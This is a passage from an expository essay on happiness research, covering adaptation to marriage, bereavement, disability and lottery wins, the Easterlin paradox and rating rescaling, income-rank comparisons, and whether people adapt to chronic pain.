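Including the person's usual level matters because cheerful people are more likely to marry, and leaving it out would make their cheerfulness look like an effect of marriage. If people adapt, the last term shrinks as the years pass. Clark and colleagues also estimated what happens in the years before each event. These are the results for women, in points on the 0 to 10 scale.

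| Event | Year before | First year after | Second year | Third year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.20 | +0.39 | +0.18 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Birth of a child | +0.20 | +0.18 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.30 |
| Death of husband | −0.53 | −1.02 | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.32 |

Men's satisfaction changed in much the same way as women's, except around divorce. It was already 0.25 points below baseline three to four years before the divorce and 0.49 points below in the final year, but only 0.07 points below in the year after. Women were least satisfied about two years before the divorce. Most of the unhappiness therefore came while the marriage was failing, and anyone who used its last year as the baseline would conclude that divorce makes men happier.

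Clark and colleagues conclude that people adapt fully to all four of these events. Lucas, using the same panel, had found that people never adapted completely to divorce or widowhood, as Mancini, Bonanno and Clark (2011) note. The two analyses may disagree partly because they measure recovery against different levels. Clark and colleagues treat being married as a separate circumstance, worth about 0.19 points, so zero in their figures seems to be the level of an unmarried person. A widow who returns to zero may still be slightly less satisfied than she was while married.

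This cannot explain why widows end up 0.32 points above zero after five years. Clark and colleagues warn that their groups of widowed people are small, and they do not correct for people who left the survey. The safest reading is that widowed people recover most or all of the life satisfaction they lost within two to eight years.

The death of someone close is nevertheless among the worst events in these surveys. Asselmann and Specht (2023) followed 989 people who had lost a partner and 276 who had lost a child, and asked them every year about their life satisfaction, happiness, sadness, anxiety and anger. They found very large losses of well-being around both events. PsyPost's *Happiness and life events* reports another analysis of German data, in which the death of a partner or child brought the biggest falls in life satisfaction, while the effects of divorce, retirement and children leaving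 home were neutral or unclear.

### Why a return to the old level can mislead

Life satisfaction tends to decline during the years when people marry, whether or not they do. This may be why the figures for marriage suggest that wives end up slightly less satisfied than if they had stayed single. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a 2012 study in which Yap, Anusic and Lucas compared people who married with similar people who did not. The married group returned to its old level of satisfaction, while the unmarried group fell below its own.

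Suppose a woman rates her life at 7.5 before her wedding and 7.5 five years later, while similar single women go from 7.5 to 7.3 over the same period. Psychologists who look only for a return to the starting level would call this complete adaptation, but marriage is still worth 0.2 points to her. Studies of bad events can miss a lasting loss in the same way, when people return to their old level of satisfaction but would otherwise have risen above it.

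People also differ widely around these averages. Lucas and colleagues found that those who reacted strongly to a change in marital status were still far from their old level of satisfaction years later, and many moved in the opposite direction to the one adaptation theory predicts. After marriage, some people stayed well above their old level and others well below it, so the average change was close to zero. The people who gained most had been less satisfied to begin with. Diener and colleagues suggest that satisfied people may already have had plenty of company and support, so a spouse added less.

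### Disability

Life satisfaction recovers less after disability than after losing a partner. Lucas followed 679 people in one national panel for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and 272 people in another for about three and a half years before and five years after. Diener and colleagues report that life satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and hardly recovered. People officially rated 100 per cent disabled were 1.20 standard deviations below their own earlier level.

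Oswald and Powdthavee found more recovery in the British Household Panel Survey, where people rate their life satisfaction from 1 to 7. Among 200 people who were too disabled to work and had at least three years of data, average satisfaction was a little over 4.2 in the year before the disability, about 3.9 in the year it began and nearly 4.1 a year later. Among 52 who also had trouble with everyday activities such as dressing or climbing stairs, average satisfaction had recovered half of its drop after two years. All these averages are imprecise.

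The starting level of 4.2 is suspiciously low compared with the average of about 5.3 among people who never reported a disability. Oswald and Powdthavee note that health sometimes worsens slowly before people report being disabled. If that happened here, people who regained half of the final drop could still have been far below their level when they were healthy.

"Disability" also covers very different conditions. Poole (2022) studied working-age people in Britain between 2009 and 2018 and found that the fall in well-being depended most on how many areas of life the disability made difficult. Many conditions also get worse over time, so people could be adapting to each stage while their satisfaction stays low because the next stage has begun. Many disabled people are also in pain, so the averages combine the effects of pain and of losing abilities.

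The evolutionary models predict this pattern poorly. They imply that people adapt fastest to changes that usually last, so a permanent disability should stop lowering life satisfaction sooner than unemployment, which usually ends. In the panel data, life satisfaction stays low during both. Marriage fits the models better, since it usually lasts and soon stops raising satisfaction.

### Satisfaction and feelings after an event

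Nearly all these studies measure life satisfaction, and people's feelings may follow a different course. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) pooled earlier studies that followed people through major events. Most events affected people's evaluations of their lives more strongly and consistently than their feelings. After the birth of a child, the two moved in opposite directions.

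The same difference may occur with illness. Oswald and Powdthavee cite a study in which Riis and colleagues repeatedly asked kidney patients on dialysis about their mood at that moment, and found little evidence that it was worse than that of healthy people. The study compared groups, so it has the same weakness as Brickman's, but it suggests that life satisfaction can fall lastingly without an equally large fall in hedonic level.

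The best evidence about money comes from Swedish lottery players. People who become richer have often changed jobs or worked longer hours, which may also affect their happiness. Lotteries avoid this problem because chance decides which players win. The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini published a large study of these players in 2020. They asked how happy the players were, how satisfied they were with life overall, and how satisfied they were with particular things such as their health, finances, home and friends. They also measured mental health with questions about anxiety, sleep and concentration.

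Large lottery prizes led to lasting gains in life satisfaction but had smaller effects on happiness, according to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a news release from the Swedish Institute for Social Research.

The winners remained more satisfied with their lives, while their feelings improved less. This is nearly the reverse of what the treadmill theory predicts, because if winners' standards rose along with their wealth, they would soon be no more satisfied than before. One possible reason for the difference is that a question about life as a whole brings money to mind, whereas people spend most of the day thinking about other things. A world of plenty might then leave people more content with their lives but not feeling much better from hour to hour.

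Two things weaken that inference. The Swedish happiness question also required an overall judgement, so it is only a rough guide to how people feel during the day. And lottery winners become richer than their neighbours, which would not happen if everyone became rich together.

### Stable baselines and what genes explain

Lykken and Tellegen's figure of 80 per cent heritability applies only to the lasting part of well-being. Luhmann and Intelisano report that later twin studies found an average heritability of 30 to 40 per cent for well-being measured on a single occasion.

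The two figures are compatible because a person's answer on one day reflects both their lasting level of satisfaction and passing influences, such as a good week at work. In the studies that Luhmann and Intelisano cite, the lasting part accounts for a third to a half of the differences in life satisfaction. If genes explain 80 per cent of the lasting part and none of the rest, they explain about 27 to 40 per cent of the differences on a single day.

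Heritability describes the differences between people, not their average level. Height is highly heritable, yet better food has made whole populations taller. That makes it a poor example for Lykken and Tellegen, who wrote that perhaps "trying to be happier is as futile as trying to be taller". Suppose one pair of identical twins both score 6 for happiness and another pair both score 8. If some change in society raises all four scores by a point, the twins are exactly as alike as before, so a twin study would give the same heritability despite the improvement.

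There is also direct evidence that baselines move. Fujita and Diener compared Germans' average life satisfaction in the first five years of a 17-year period with their average in the last five. Diener and colleagues report that it had changed significantly for 24 per cent of them, and by about two standard deviations or more for 9 per cent. Most people's satisfaction had not changed detectably, so a stable baseline describes them reasonably well, though it does not describe everyone.

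These findings led Diener and colleagues to revise the treadmill theory. In their version, the baseline is positive, differs from person to person, and is separate for each component of well-being. In an eight-year Australian study, for example, changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage had a correlation of 0.48, so changes in one accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Baselines can also shift, and people differ in how far they adapt to the same event. The revised theory fits the evidence much better than the original but predicts less, because it does not specify which changes will last.

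### What slows adaptation

Several psychologists have tried to fill that gap by looking at attention. Daniel Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that a circumstance affects people's feelings for as long as it draws their attention. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert added that people try to explain what happens to them and stop thinking about it once they have. On this view, the woman with the new house adapts to it because dry walls give her nothing to think about, while her back still draws her attention every morning. Diener and colleagues wrote in 2006 that nobody had rigorously tested these theories. They also doubted that attention could explain all the results, including why unemployment still affects people after they have found new jobs.

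Luhmann and Intelisano describe a more detailed account, developed by the psychologists Kennon Sheldon and Sonja Lyubomirsky, of how people adapt to good changes. A pay rise brings a series of pleasant events, such as dinners in good restaurants. Each dinner gives less pleasure than the last, and the diner comes to expect food of that standard. Variety slows both processes, so someone who spends the extra money on many different things should enjoy it for longer than someone who spends it all on restaurants. Appreciating each event should also help. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky found initial support for this in a short study that followed people over time. On their account, the woman might have kept enjoying her garden if she had planted something new every spring.

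Variety may not help if it includes rare extremes. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, people judge an experience partly by where it falls between the worst and best they have known. If a man's dinners have ranged in quality from 3 to 5, a dinner of 5 is at the top of his range. After a single banquet of 9, the same dinner is only a third of the way up. In the theory, people also judge an experience by how many past ones were worse, and the banquet hardly changes that count, so by this measure the dinner should seem about as good as before. To the extent that the range matters, people in a world of plenty would do better with many moderate pleasures than with an occasional spectacular one.

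Adaptation also depends on the person. Diener and colleagues report that people who tend to reinterpret a bad situation have more pleasant feelings than those who suppress their emotions, and that optimists more often try to change the situation. Disabled people may therefore adapt partly by finding new activities and getting practical help. A society could make both easier, even if it could not cure the disability.

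Changes in life satisfaction fade to very different degrees. The table gives averages, and many individuals depart from them.

| How far the effect fades | Change | Time and qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | Marriage | About two years, though married people may stay above similar single people |
| Fully | Birth of a child | Between one and two years, followed by a few years slightly below the old level |
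| Fully or partly | Divorce | Analyses disagree, and the fall can begin up to four years before the divorce |
| Mostly or fully | Death of a partner | Two to eight years |
| Partly or hardly at all | Disability | Half the fall within two years in a small British group, but very little in five to seven years in larger samples |
| Hardly at all | Unemployment | Satisfaction stays low for as long as it lasts, at least among men |
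| Hardly at all | Large lottery win | The gain in satisfaction lasts, but the effect on happiness is smaller |

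## Comparison with others, and whether richer societies become happier

In a world of plenty, everybody would become richer at once, and whether they enjoyed it would depend partly on what they compared their lives with. Suppose a nurse gets a rise of £200 a month.

| What she compares her pay with | Only she gets the rise | Everyone gets the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Her own past pay | Pleased at first, then used to it | Pleased at first, then used to it |
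| Other people's pay | Pleased for as long as she stays ahead | Not pleased at all |

Adaptation wears away a gain whether or not other people share it. Comparison with others can leave a private gain intact for years but makes a shared one worthless from the start. Most people probably make both comparisons, and they also care about what the money buys. Leaving adaptation aside, we can write

happiness = a × (own income) + b × (own income − other people's average income)

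If the nurse alone earns one unit more, her happiness rises by a + b. If everyone earns one unit more, the second term stays the same and her happiness rises only by a. So shared growth fails to raise happiness only if a is zero, and it can be well worth having even if people envy their neighbours.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the American economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country. But Americans were about as happy in 1970 as in 1946, although the country's income had almost doubled. O'Connor (2026), in *Richard A. Easterlin*, says the economist Moses Abramovitz coined the name "Easterlin paradox" in 1979.

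Easterlin's main explanation was comparison with others. Rich people are happier because they compare themselves with people who have less, and growth does not make people happier because everyone else's income rises too. In the formula, b is large and a is close to zero. Adaptation alone would not explain both findings, because if people got completely used to their incomes, those who had been rich for years would be no happier than those who had been poor for years.

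Easterlin also claimed at first that rich countries were hardly happier than poor ones. Veenhoven reanalysed Easterlin's figures and found correlations between national wealth and average happiness of 0.51 in one set of 14 countries and 0.59 in another set of 9. Easterlin had drawn his graph with a wealth axis two and a half times as long as the happiness axis, which made the relationship look flat. But with so few countries, chance alone would produce correlations this strong about 6 and 9 per cent of the time respectively, so Easterlin had some reason to call the relationship uncertain. Veenhoven's better evidence is a correlation of 0.84 in a 1975 Gallup survey that included poor parts of Africa and Asia.

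Easterlin later accepted that richer countries are happier, and this is now part of the paradox. It is awkward for the comparison theory, because if people cared only about their income relative to their compatriots', average happiness should be the same in rich and poor countries. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, found that income made roughly as much difference to life satisfaction between countries as between individuals, which suggests that absolute income matters a lot.

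Rich countries differ from poor ones in more than income. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), a review of the dispute, describes Easterlin's "head-start" hypothesis. The countries that grew first, mostly in north-western Europe, were also the first to protect workers and support people who lost their jobs. If those policies made people happier, rich countries would be happier today even if income had no effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to follow countries as they grow.

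### Do countries that grow faster gain more happiness?

Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so Easterlin and O'Connor (2020), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, looked only at long-run trends. For each country, they fitted a straight line through its happiness ratings to find the average change per year, and calculated its average economic growth rate over the same period. They then checked whether happiness had risen more in the countries that grew faster.

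In 54 countries from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, followed for 28 years on average, each extra percentage point of economic growth was associated with happiness rising by an extra 0.001 points a year. In 96 countries from the Gallup World Poll, followed for 14 years on average, the figure was 0.002. Neither figure differed significantly from zero. Easterlin and O'Connor calculate that a country that raised its growth rate by one percentage point would take 1,000 years to gain one point of happiness at the first rate, or 500 years at the second.

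These samples leave out formerly socialist countries whose happiness surveys began only after their economies had collapsed. Happiness ratings and incomes both rose quickly as these countries recovered, but Easterlin and O'Connor argue that this is weak evidence about long-run growth. When they include the 13 such countries in the World Values sample, the figure rises to 0.005 and becomes significant. Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, in *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, question leaving these countries out and would rather treat them as a natural experiment in how fast growth affects happiness. But the collapse also took away guaranteed jobs and health care, so Easterlin and O'Connor have good reason to treat the recovery separately.

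Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven used 118 series of happiness ratings, each at least 20 years long, from 48 countries. Happiness rose in 67 of the series and fell in 25. It tended to rise more where the economy grew faster, with a correlation of 0.28, or 0.18 without Hungary, Poland and Romania. Each percentage point of economic growth was associated with a gain in happiness of 0.0035 points a year. They write that a typical growth rate of 2.2 per cent would therefore add a point in 25 years, but by their own figure it would take about 130 years.

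The two sides' estimates differ less than their conclusions do, and describing the effect of growth in centuries makes it sound smaller than it is. We can judge its size by comparing it with the happiness growth would bring if there were no paradox. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) provides a benchmark from more than 1.5 million Gallup interviews. Other things being equal, a person with twice another's income is on average about 0.3 points happier on a scale from 0 to 10. If the same relationship held for countries over time, an extra percentage point of growth would raise happiness by about 0.004 points a year.

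| Source of the estimate | Happiness gained per year from one extra percentage point of growth | Years to gain one point |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: differences between individuals | 0.004 | 250 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, World Values, 54 countries | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, Gallup, 96 countries | 0.002 | 500 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, World Values, all 67 countries | 0.005 | 200 |
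| Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven, 48 countries | 0.0035 | about 290 |

Even without the paradox, a country would need 250 years. In the formula, the benchmark measures a + b, because a person who is richer than others gains in both ways, while the national trends measure only a. Easterlin and O'Connor's estimates without the recovering countries suggest that between a quarter and a half of the benefit of a higher income remains when everybody's income rises, while Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven's estimate suggests that most of it does. These comparisons are rough because the surveys use different questions and scales, and much besides income changes over 30 years. An effect too small to distinguish from zero may also be hard to distinguish from the benchmark.

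In 2026, Oparina and colleagues compared changes in income and happiness from 2009 to 2019. Economic growth was associated with rising happiness in poor and middle-income countries, but not in rich ones. In poor countries, this held even after the researchers adjusted for health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption. Among middle-income countries, however, the richer ones were no happier than the poorer ones after the same adjustments.

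O'Connor replies that year-to-year changes over eleven years mostly reflect booms and slumps, although Oparina and colleagues tried to correct for these by including unemployment. In the longer series, he finds no stronger link between growth and life satisfaction in poor countries than in rich ones. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell, though the country's other troubles may have contributed. The disagreement about poor countries remains unresolved. Rich countries matter more to the question of plenty, and O'Connor and Oparina's team agree that further growth in those countries has no clear link with how people rate their lives.

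Comparison with others may not be the only reason growth can fail to make people happier. O'Connor lists several ways growth can make people worse off, including pollution, congestion and a loss of trust. In China, unemployment rose and the state cut back welfare while the economy boomed. Researchers he cites found that happiness is more likely to rise with growth where inequality is not increasing and people continue to trust each other. If such harms have offset the benefits of growth, a society that became rich without them could become happier than the past record suggests.

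A nation's happiness can change even if the paradox holds. Most countries in Easterlin and O'Connor's data became happier over the long run, and Easterlin attributed much of the variation between them to full employment and social safety nets.

### Whether people have been marking their lives more strictly

All these studies take the ratings at face value. But ratings would also stay flat if people became more satisfied while rating their lives by a stricter standard. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) calculates how American well-being would have changed if people had rescaled their ratings this way.

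They used a survey question that asks people to imagine a ladder. Step 10 is the best possible life for them and step 0 the worst. The best life an American could imagine in 1959 did not include a mobile phone or the internet, so step 10 may have meant something better by 2008. Prati and Senik contrast two explanations for flat ratings:

- Treadmill: rating = f(satisfaction(circumstances, standards))
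- Rescaling: rating = f(satisfaction(circumstances), standards)

Here f turns a level of satisfaction into a number on the ladder. In the treadmill version, rising standards make people less satisfied with the same life, while in the rescaling version they change only the number people give.

Current ratings alone cannot separate the two, but between 1959 and 2008 pollsters also asked Americans where they had stood on the ladder five years earlier. On average, people placed themselves 0.74 steps lower in the past than in the present. If they were right, average ratings should have risen by about that much every five years, but they hardly rose.

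Prati and Senik explain the mismatch by supposing that people rate both the present and the past on today's scale. If so, the difference between the two ratings measures how much satisfaction has changed, and the difference between people's rating of a year at the time and their later rating of it measures how far the scale has moved.

For example, Americans in 1959–63 rated their lives 6.59 on average. In the next five-year period, they rated their current lives 6.81 and their lives five years earlier 5.92. Prati and Senik add 0.12 to the 5.92 to correct for memory, which makes 6.04. The life that people once rated 6.59 is therefore at 6.04 on the new ladder, so the ladder has moved up by 0.55. Adding 0.55 to 6.81 gives 7.36, the new level of satisfaction on the 1959–63 ladder.

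This calculation assumes that the whole ladder shifts upwards. But the bottom may instead stay where it was while the steps get further apart. Each new step is then worth 6.59 ÷ 6.04, or 1.09 old ones, and the new level is 6.81 × 1.09, or about 7.43. Prati and Senik repeat the calculation for each period, adding up the shifts under the first assumption or multiplying the stretches under the second.

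| Period | Current rating | Rating of five years earlier | Reconstructed level if the ladder shifts | Reconstructed level if it stretches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | 6.59 | 5.91 | 6.59 | 6.59 |
| 1964–68 | 6.81 | 5.92 | 7.36 | 7.43 |
| 1969–73 | 6.52 | 5.62 | 8.13 | 8.43 |
| 2004–08 | 7.11 | 6.57 | 12.68 | 17.21 |

Americans' reported satisfaction rose by about half a point over 45 years, and changes in the surveys may explain the increase. Their reconstructed satisfaction roughly doubled or rose to more than two and a half times its starting level, while income per person almost tripled. On this reading, economic growth made Americans much more satisfied, but their ratings didn't show it.

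These totals are too large to take literally. If the ladder shifted, the average American's life in 2004–08 was better than the best life people could imagine in 1959. The worst possible life in 2004–08 would have been 5.57 on the old ladder, only a step below the average life in 1959. Prati and Senik consider both their own series and the flat one implausibly extreme and expect the truth to lie in between.

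### What Prati and Senik assume about memory

The calculation works only if people remember how satisfied they were. Easterlin thought they instead work out how satisfied they would be with their old life now. A man who remembers that he earned less and lived in a smaller flat five years ago would then give that time a low rating, even if he had been perfectly satisfied. This explains the same answers without any rescaling.

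Prati and Senik also assume that people misremember by the same average amount however far back they look. To measure that amount, they surveyed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and found that people remembered their satisfaction as 0.12 steps lower than they had reported. To test whether the error stays constant, they asked 557 people in Britain to recall their incomes, and the average error was about the same after two years as after one. But people can look up or work out their incomes, and the test covered only two years rather than five.

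Many people believe that life generally gets better, and this belief could distort a five-year memory far more than a two-week one, since hardly anyone expects their life to improve noticeably in two weeks. The size of the error matters because Prati and Senik apply the correction nine times. In the version where the ladder shifts, an error of 0.74 steps, about six times the 0.12 they measured, would eliminate the entire hidden gain. They tried errors of up to 0.6 steps, five times the measured one, which still leaves a rise of about 1.8 points.

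People sometimes think the past was better. Ukrainians rated their lives at 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion. But in 2023 they rated their lives of five years earlier at 6.56. Taken at face value, the ratings imply that the war did not reduce Ukrainians' satisfaction at all, which is hard to believe. Rescaling could explain this, since people in wartime may call a life tolerable that they would once have called bad. Other researchers have suggested that the war affected some regions much more than others.

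Some of Prati and Senik's other checks are weaker than they look. Among 990 people in Britain, the corrected measure correlated more strongly than the ordinary one with people's own statements about whether they were more satisfied than a year ago (0.53 to 0.60, against 0.34). But both the corrected measure and those statements depend on how people now see the past year, so they would agree even if people misremembered that year. The German data from the 1980s are more impressive, because changes in the corrected measure predicted marriages and births in the following year better than changes in ordinary ratings did.

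The same German data cast doubt on some of the evidence for adaptation. In the year people had a child, their ordinary ratings fell by 0.15 points. The corrected measure rose by 0.20 points if the ladder stretches, but by too little to distinguish from zero if it shifts. New parents who seem to have got used to their children may instead have raised their idea of the best possible life.

Rescaling could also affect the dispute about growth. If people in fast-growing countries raise their standards fastest, their ratings will understate their gains the most, and researchers will find too weak a link between growth and happiness. Flat ratings are therefore poor evidence that people have not benefited from plenty. But we cannot determine from the reconstructed series how much they have benefited, and because it measures life satisfaction, it does not show whether Americans' days became more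 pleasant.

### Richer neighbours and better-paid colleagues

Someone with rich neighbours might likewise rate their own life by a stricter standard without feeling any worse. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, checked this using a survey that followed 8,944 Americans between 1987 and 1994. It asked them to rate their happiness from 1 to 7 and to answer other questions about their well-being and behaviour. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more reported being less happy. Luttmer concluded from the other answers that they were not simply defining happiness differently, which means that b in the formula is above zero.

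Later work suggests that neighbours may be the wrong people to study when measuring the effects of income comparisons. *Where the streets have no name*, an American study from 2014, found that people who thought their neighbours earned more were less satisfied with their own income but happier overall. Those whose age group earned more were less happy. Rich neighbours can bring benefits, such as a more pleasant area, that hide the effect of any envy. Research at the Aix-Marseille School of Economics found that an area's social and economic features fully explained why people with richer neighbours in the same zip code were more satisfied with life.

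Noy and Sin (2020) combined survey answers with official records and found that happiness depends mainly on a person's income rank, and much more on rank at work than in the neighbourhood. Well-paid people may also be happier for other reasons, so the researchers looked at workers whom mass layoffs had forced into new workplaces. These workers had less choice about their colleagues, and the results supported the view that colleagues' incomes affect happiness.

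### Whether plenty would leave people fighting over rank

If happiness depends on rank, high rank would stay as scarce as ever in a world of plenty, and making incomes more equal might not help much. A worker who earns £1 less than all her colleagues ranks last, just as she would if she earned half as much as they do. Exactly equal incomes would remove the income ranking, but people would still differ in looks, talent and popularity.

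One reply is that people can belong to many groups and compare themselves on many measures. For example, three friends who all play chess, sing and run can compare themselves in each activity.

| | Chess | Singing | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ben | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Cleo | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Suppose Ana is best at chess, Ben at singing and Cleo at running, and each comes second in one of the other two activities and third in the other. If they care equally about all three, everyone comes second on average, so the extra activities have spread rank more evenly without raising the average. But if each cares mostly about the activity they are best at, all three can feel that they are winning. Adding activities therefore helps only if people care most about the things they are good at.

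The chance of being the best at something also depends on the size of the group. In a club of ten people with 20 unrelated activities, a typical member's chance is 88 per cent. Among a thousand people it is 2 per cent. Both figures are lower in practice because people who are good at one activity tend to be good at others. Nearly everyone could still excel at something if they spent their time in small clubs and didn't measure themselves against the best performers in the world.

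The evidence only partly supports this reply. Veenhoven describes research by the philosopher Alex Michalos in which people judged their lives by several standards at once, including what they wanted, what they had expected and what others had, which suggests that rank is only one influence among several. But in the studies of income, people were hurt by comparisons with colleagues and people of the same age, and nobody chooses these groups in order to look good beside them. A world without human labour would have no workplaces like today's, and we do not know which groups people would compare themselves with instead.

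Choosing what to care about also fails to provide much of the esteem that comes with high status, though it can provide the private satisfaction of doing well. Ana may be proud of her chess, but Ben and Cleo will not admire her for it if they find chess dull. Fame and leadership depend on other people's attention, which stays limited however many clubs there are.

Even so, competition for rank need not cancel the benefits of plenty. When people compare themselves with the average, the gains of those above it balance the losses of those below, both before and after everyone becomes richer, so whatever people gain from the goods themselves is a net gain. The exception is a society in which people compare themselves only with those above them, which makes nearly everyone feel worse.

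The gain should be largest for things that people enjoy without comparing what they have with what others have. O'Connor reports Easterlin's view that people compare less over family and health than over money. If he was right, a woman with a bad back would benefit as much from a cure that everyone received as from one that she alone could afford.

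## Whether people get used to chronic pain

A cure that everybody receives makes people lastingly happier only if their pain would otherwise have kept making them unhappy. Acute pain follows an injury, an operation or an illness and usually goes away within 30 days with or without treatment, according to *Suzetrigine* (2026), a review of a new painkiller. *The effect of chronic pain on life satisfaction* (McNamee and Mendolia, 2014) defines chronic pain as pain that lasts beyond the normal time of healing, or for longer than three to six months. People whose pain stops no longer count as having chronic pain, so chronic pain keeps hurting by definition, but how far it keeps lowering people's happiness is an open question.

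The strength of a pain and its effect on life satisfaction can change separately. Suppose the woman with the injured back rates her pain at 6 out of 10 both one year and five years after the accident. She rates her life at 5 the first time and 7 the second, because she has found work she can do standing up. She has adapted, but her back hurts as much as before. *Life satisfaction in patients with long-term non-malignant pain* (Silvemark, Källmén and colleagues, 2008) treats life satisfaction as the gap between a patient's reality and their needs or wants, so it measures contentment more than pain.

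Pain also differs from *nociception*, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli. The International Association for the Study of Pain, whose definition appears in *Alcohol use and the pain system*, calls pain "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". An animal can therefore detect and avoid harm without necessarily feeling pain.

### Why pain should not fade while damage continues

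Rayo and Becker's model implies that an incurable injury should stop bothering people. But the body has no reliable signal that an injury is incurable, and ignoring an injury can be dangerous. Nesse and Schulkin (2019) explain in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* that pain makes an animal escape from what is damaging it and then limits its movements while the tissue heals. People born without the ability to feel pain damage their joints and die early. Patients with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to wear out their joints faster.

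Every step on a sprained ankle can do more damage, so pain is as useful on the hundredth step as on the first. According to *Recent Advances in Artificial Sensory Neurons*, pain receptors do not respond any less as a harmful stimulus continues. After an injury, the nervous system often reacts more strongly than before, so that a light touch hurts. This *sensitisation*, the opposite of adaptation, protects the injured part while it heals.

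Much pain nevertheless seems unnecessary, since people can often take painkillers without coming to harm. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse explains this with the *smoke-detector principle*. People put up with a detector that goes off when they burn toast because a detector that missed a fire could cost them their lives. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, shows that if a defence gives complete protection, an animal should use it whenever

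probability of danger > cost of the defence ÷ cost of the harm

Suppose that resting an injured leg for a day lowers an ancestor's reproductive success by 1 unit, and that a further injury, which rest would have prevented, lowers it by 100. Pain that makes her rest is then worth having whenever the daily risk of further injury is above 1 per cent, even if most of the pain is a false alarm.

| Daily risk of further injury | Cost of resting for 100 days | Expected cost of not resting for 100 days |
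|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 500 |
| 2% | 100 | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 50 |

At a risk of 2 per cent, her pain is a false alarm on 98 days out of 100, yet resting every day reduces her reproductive success only half as much as never resting. If the risk stays the same, pain is as useful on the fifty-first day as on the first. Her suffering affects natural selection only where it reduces her reproductive success, so selection could favour a great deal of pain that does her no good.

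But by the same calculation, the pain should stop once the risk falls below 1 per cent. The principle can explain why a leg hurts for some weeks after it has probably healed, but not why a back hurts for twenty years. Nesse and Schulkin turn to sensitisation to explain such lasting pain. Pain lowers the threshold for further pain, which can lower the threshold again. They speculate that chronic pain begins when the mechanisms that normally stop this loop fail, which would make it a malfunction of a useful system.

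### An experiment with injured squid

In *Nociceptive Sensitization Reduces Predation Risk*, Crook, Dickson and colleagues (2014) tested whether sensitisation helps an injured animal survive. They cut the tip off one arm of each of 36 squid. Sixteen had first received an anaesthetic, which wore off within hours but prevented sensitisation from developing. Six hours after the injury, the squid showed no measurable difficulty in moving. The researchers then let black sea bass hunt them for 30 minutes.

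Oceanbites' *Making the best of a bad situation* reports that about 75 per cent of uninjured squid survived encounters with bass. A little under half of the injured squid with normal sensitisation survived, as did less than a quarter of those given an anaesthetic to prevent it. The bass chased injured squid from further away whether or not the squid had received the anaesthetic, so the injury itself attracted them. But the sensitised squid began to defend themselves sooner. Crook and colleagues also gave the anaesthetic to 16 uninjured squid, and it did not reduce their survival, so the drug alone cannot explain the deaths.

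The size of the benefit is uncertain because the groups were small (20 and 16). Lee (2014), in *Pain's Benefit to Squid May Hold Clues to Chronic Human Pain*, notes that nobody knows whether squid feel pain as people do. The experiment is good evidence that a heightened response to danger can be useful for hours after an injury, and *Nociceptive Biology of Molluscs and Arthropods* describes squid that stayed sensitised for at least two days. Neither finding shows that pain lasting for years was ever useful.

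### Life satisfaction after years of pain

The largest study of adaptation to chronic pain, by McNamee and Mendolia, uses a yearly Australian panel survey in which people rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. It covers 90,142 answers from about 17,800 people, of whom about 6 per cent reported chronic pain in a typical year. Most of those in pain were fairly satisfied, giving a rating of 6 or more in 81 per cent of their answers, compared with 94 per cent for everyone else.

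McNamee and Mendolia found that people in chronic pain rated their lives 0.78 points lower than other people with the same household income. The gap shrank to 0.34 once they allowed for other health conditions. It was only 0.09 when they compared each person's years with and without pain and also allowed for changes in health, work and marriage.

The figure of 0.78 is probably too high, because ill and gloomy people are more likely to report chronic pain. But 0.09 may be too low. If a woman loses her job because of a bad back, this analysis counts her unhappiness as an effect of losing the job. The comparison also leaves out people who were in pain in every year of the survey, because they have no pain-free year to compare, and some of them may be the worst affected.

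To measure adaptation, McNamee and Mendolia added the share of the previous three years that each person had spent in chronic pain. The table shows the estimated loss of life satisfaction for people who are in pain now.

| Years in chronic pain, out of the previous three | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.143 | −0.133 | −0.151 |
| One | −0.132 | −0.100 | −0.174 |
| Two | −0.120 | −0.066 | −0.20 |
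| Three | −0.109 | −0.032 | −0.22 |

On average, people had adapted by about 24 per cent after three years. Women had adapted by more than 70 per cent, while men had become less satisfied. McNamee and Mendolia suggest that women may manage long illnesses more actively and that men may suffer more from being unable to work, but they did not test either explanation.

These figures come from an equation that gives an odd result elsewhere:

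change in life satisfaction = −0.143P − 0.195S + 0.229(P × S)

P is 1 for someone in chronic pain now and 0 for anyone else, and S is the share of the previous three years spent in pain. After three years of pain, the formula gives a loss of 0.109 points for someone still in pain and 0.195 for someone whose pain has just ended. This straight-line formula probably fits long-term patients badly, since it implies that a cure would make them less satisfied, so the 24 per cent is only a rough estimate. Among the minority of patients who said when their pain had begun, its duration made no clear difference to their satisfaction.

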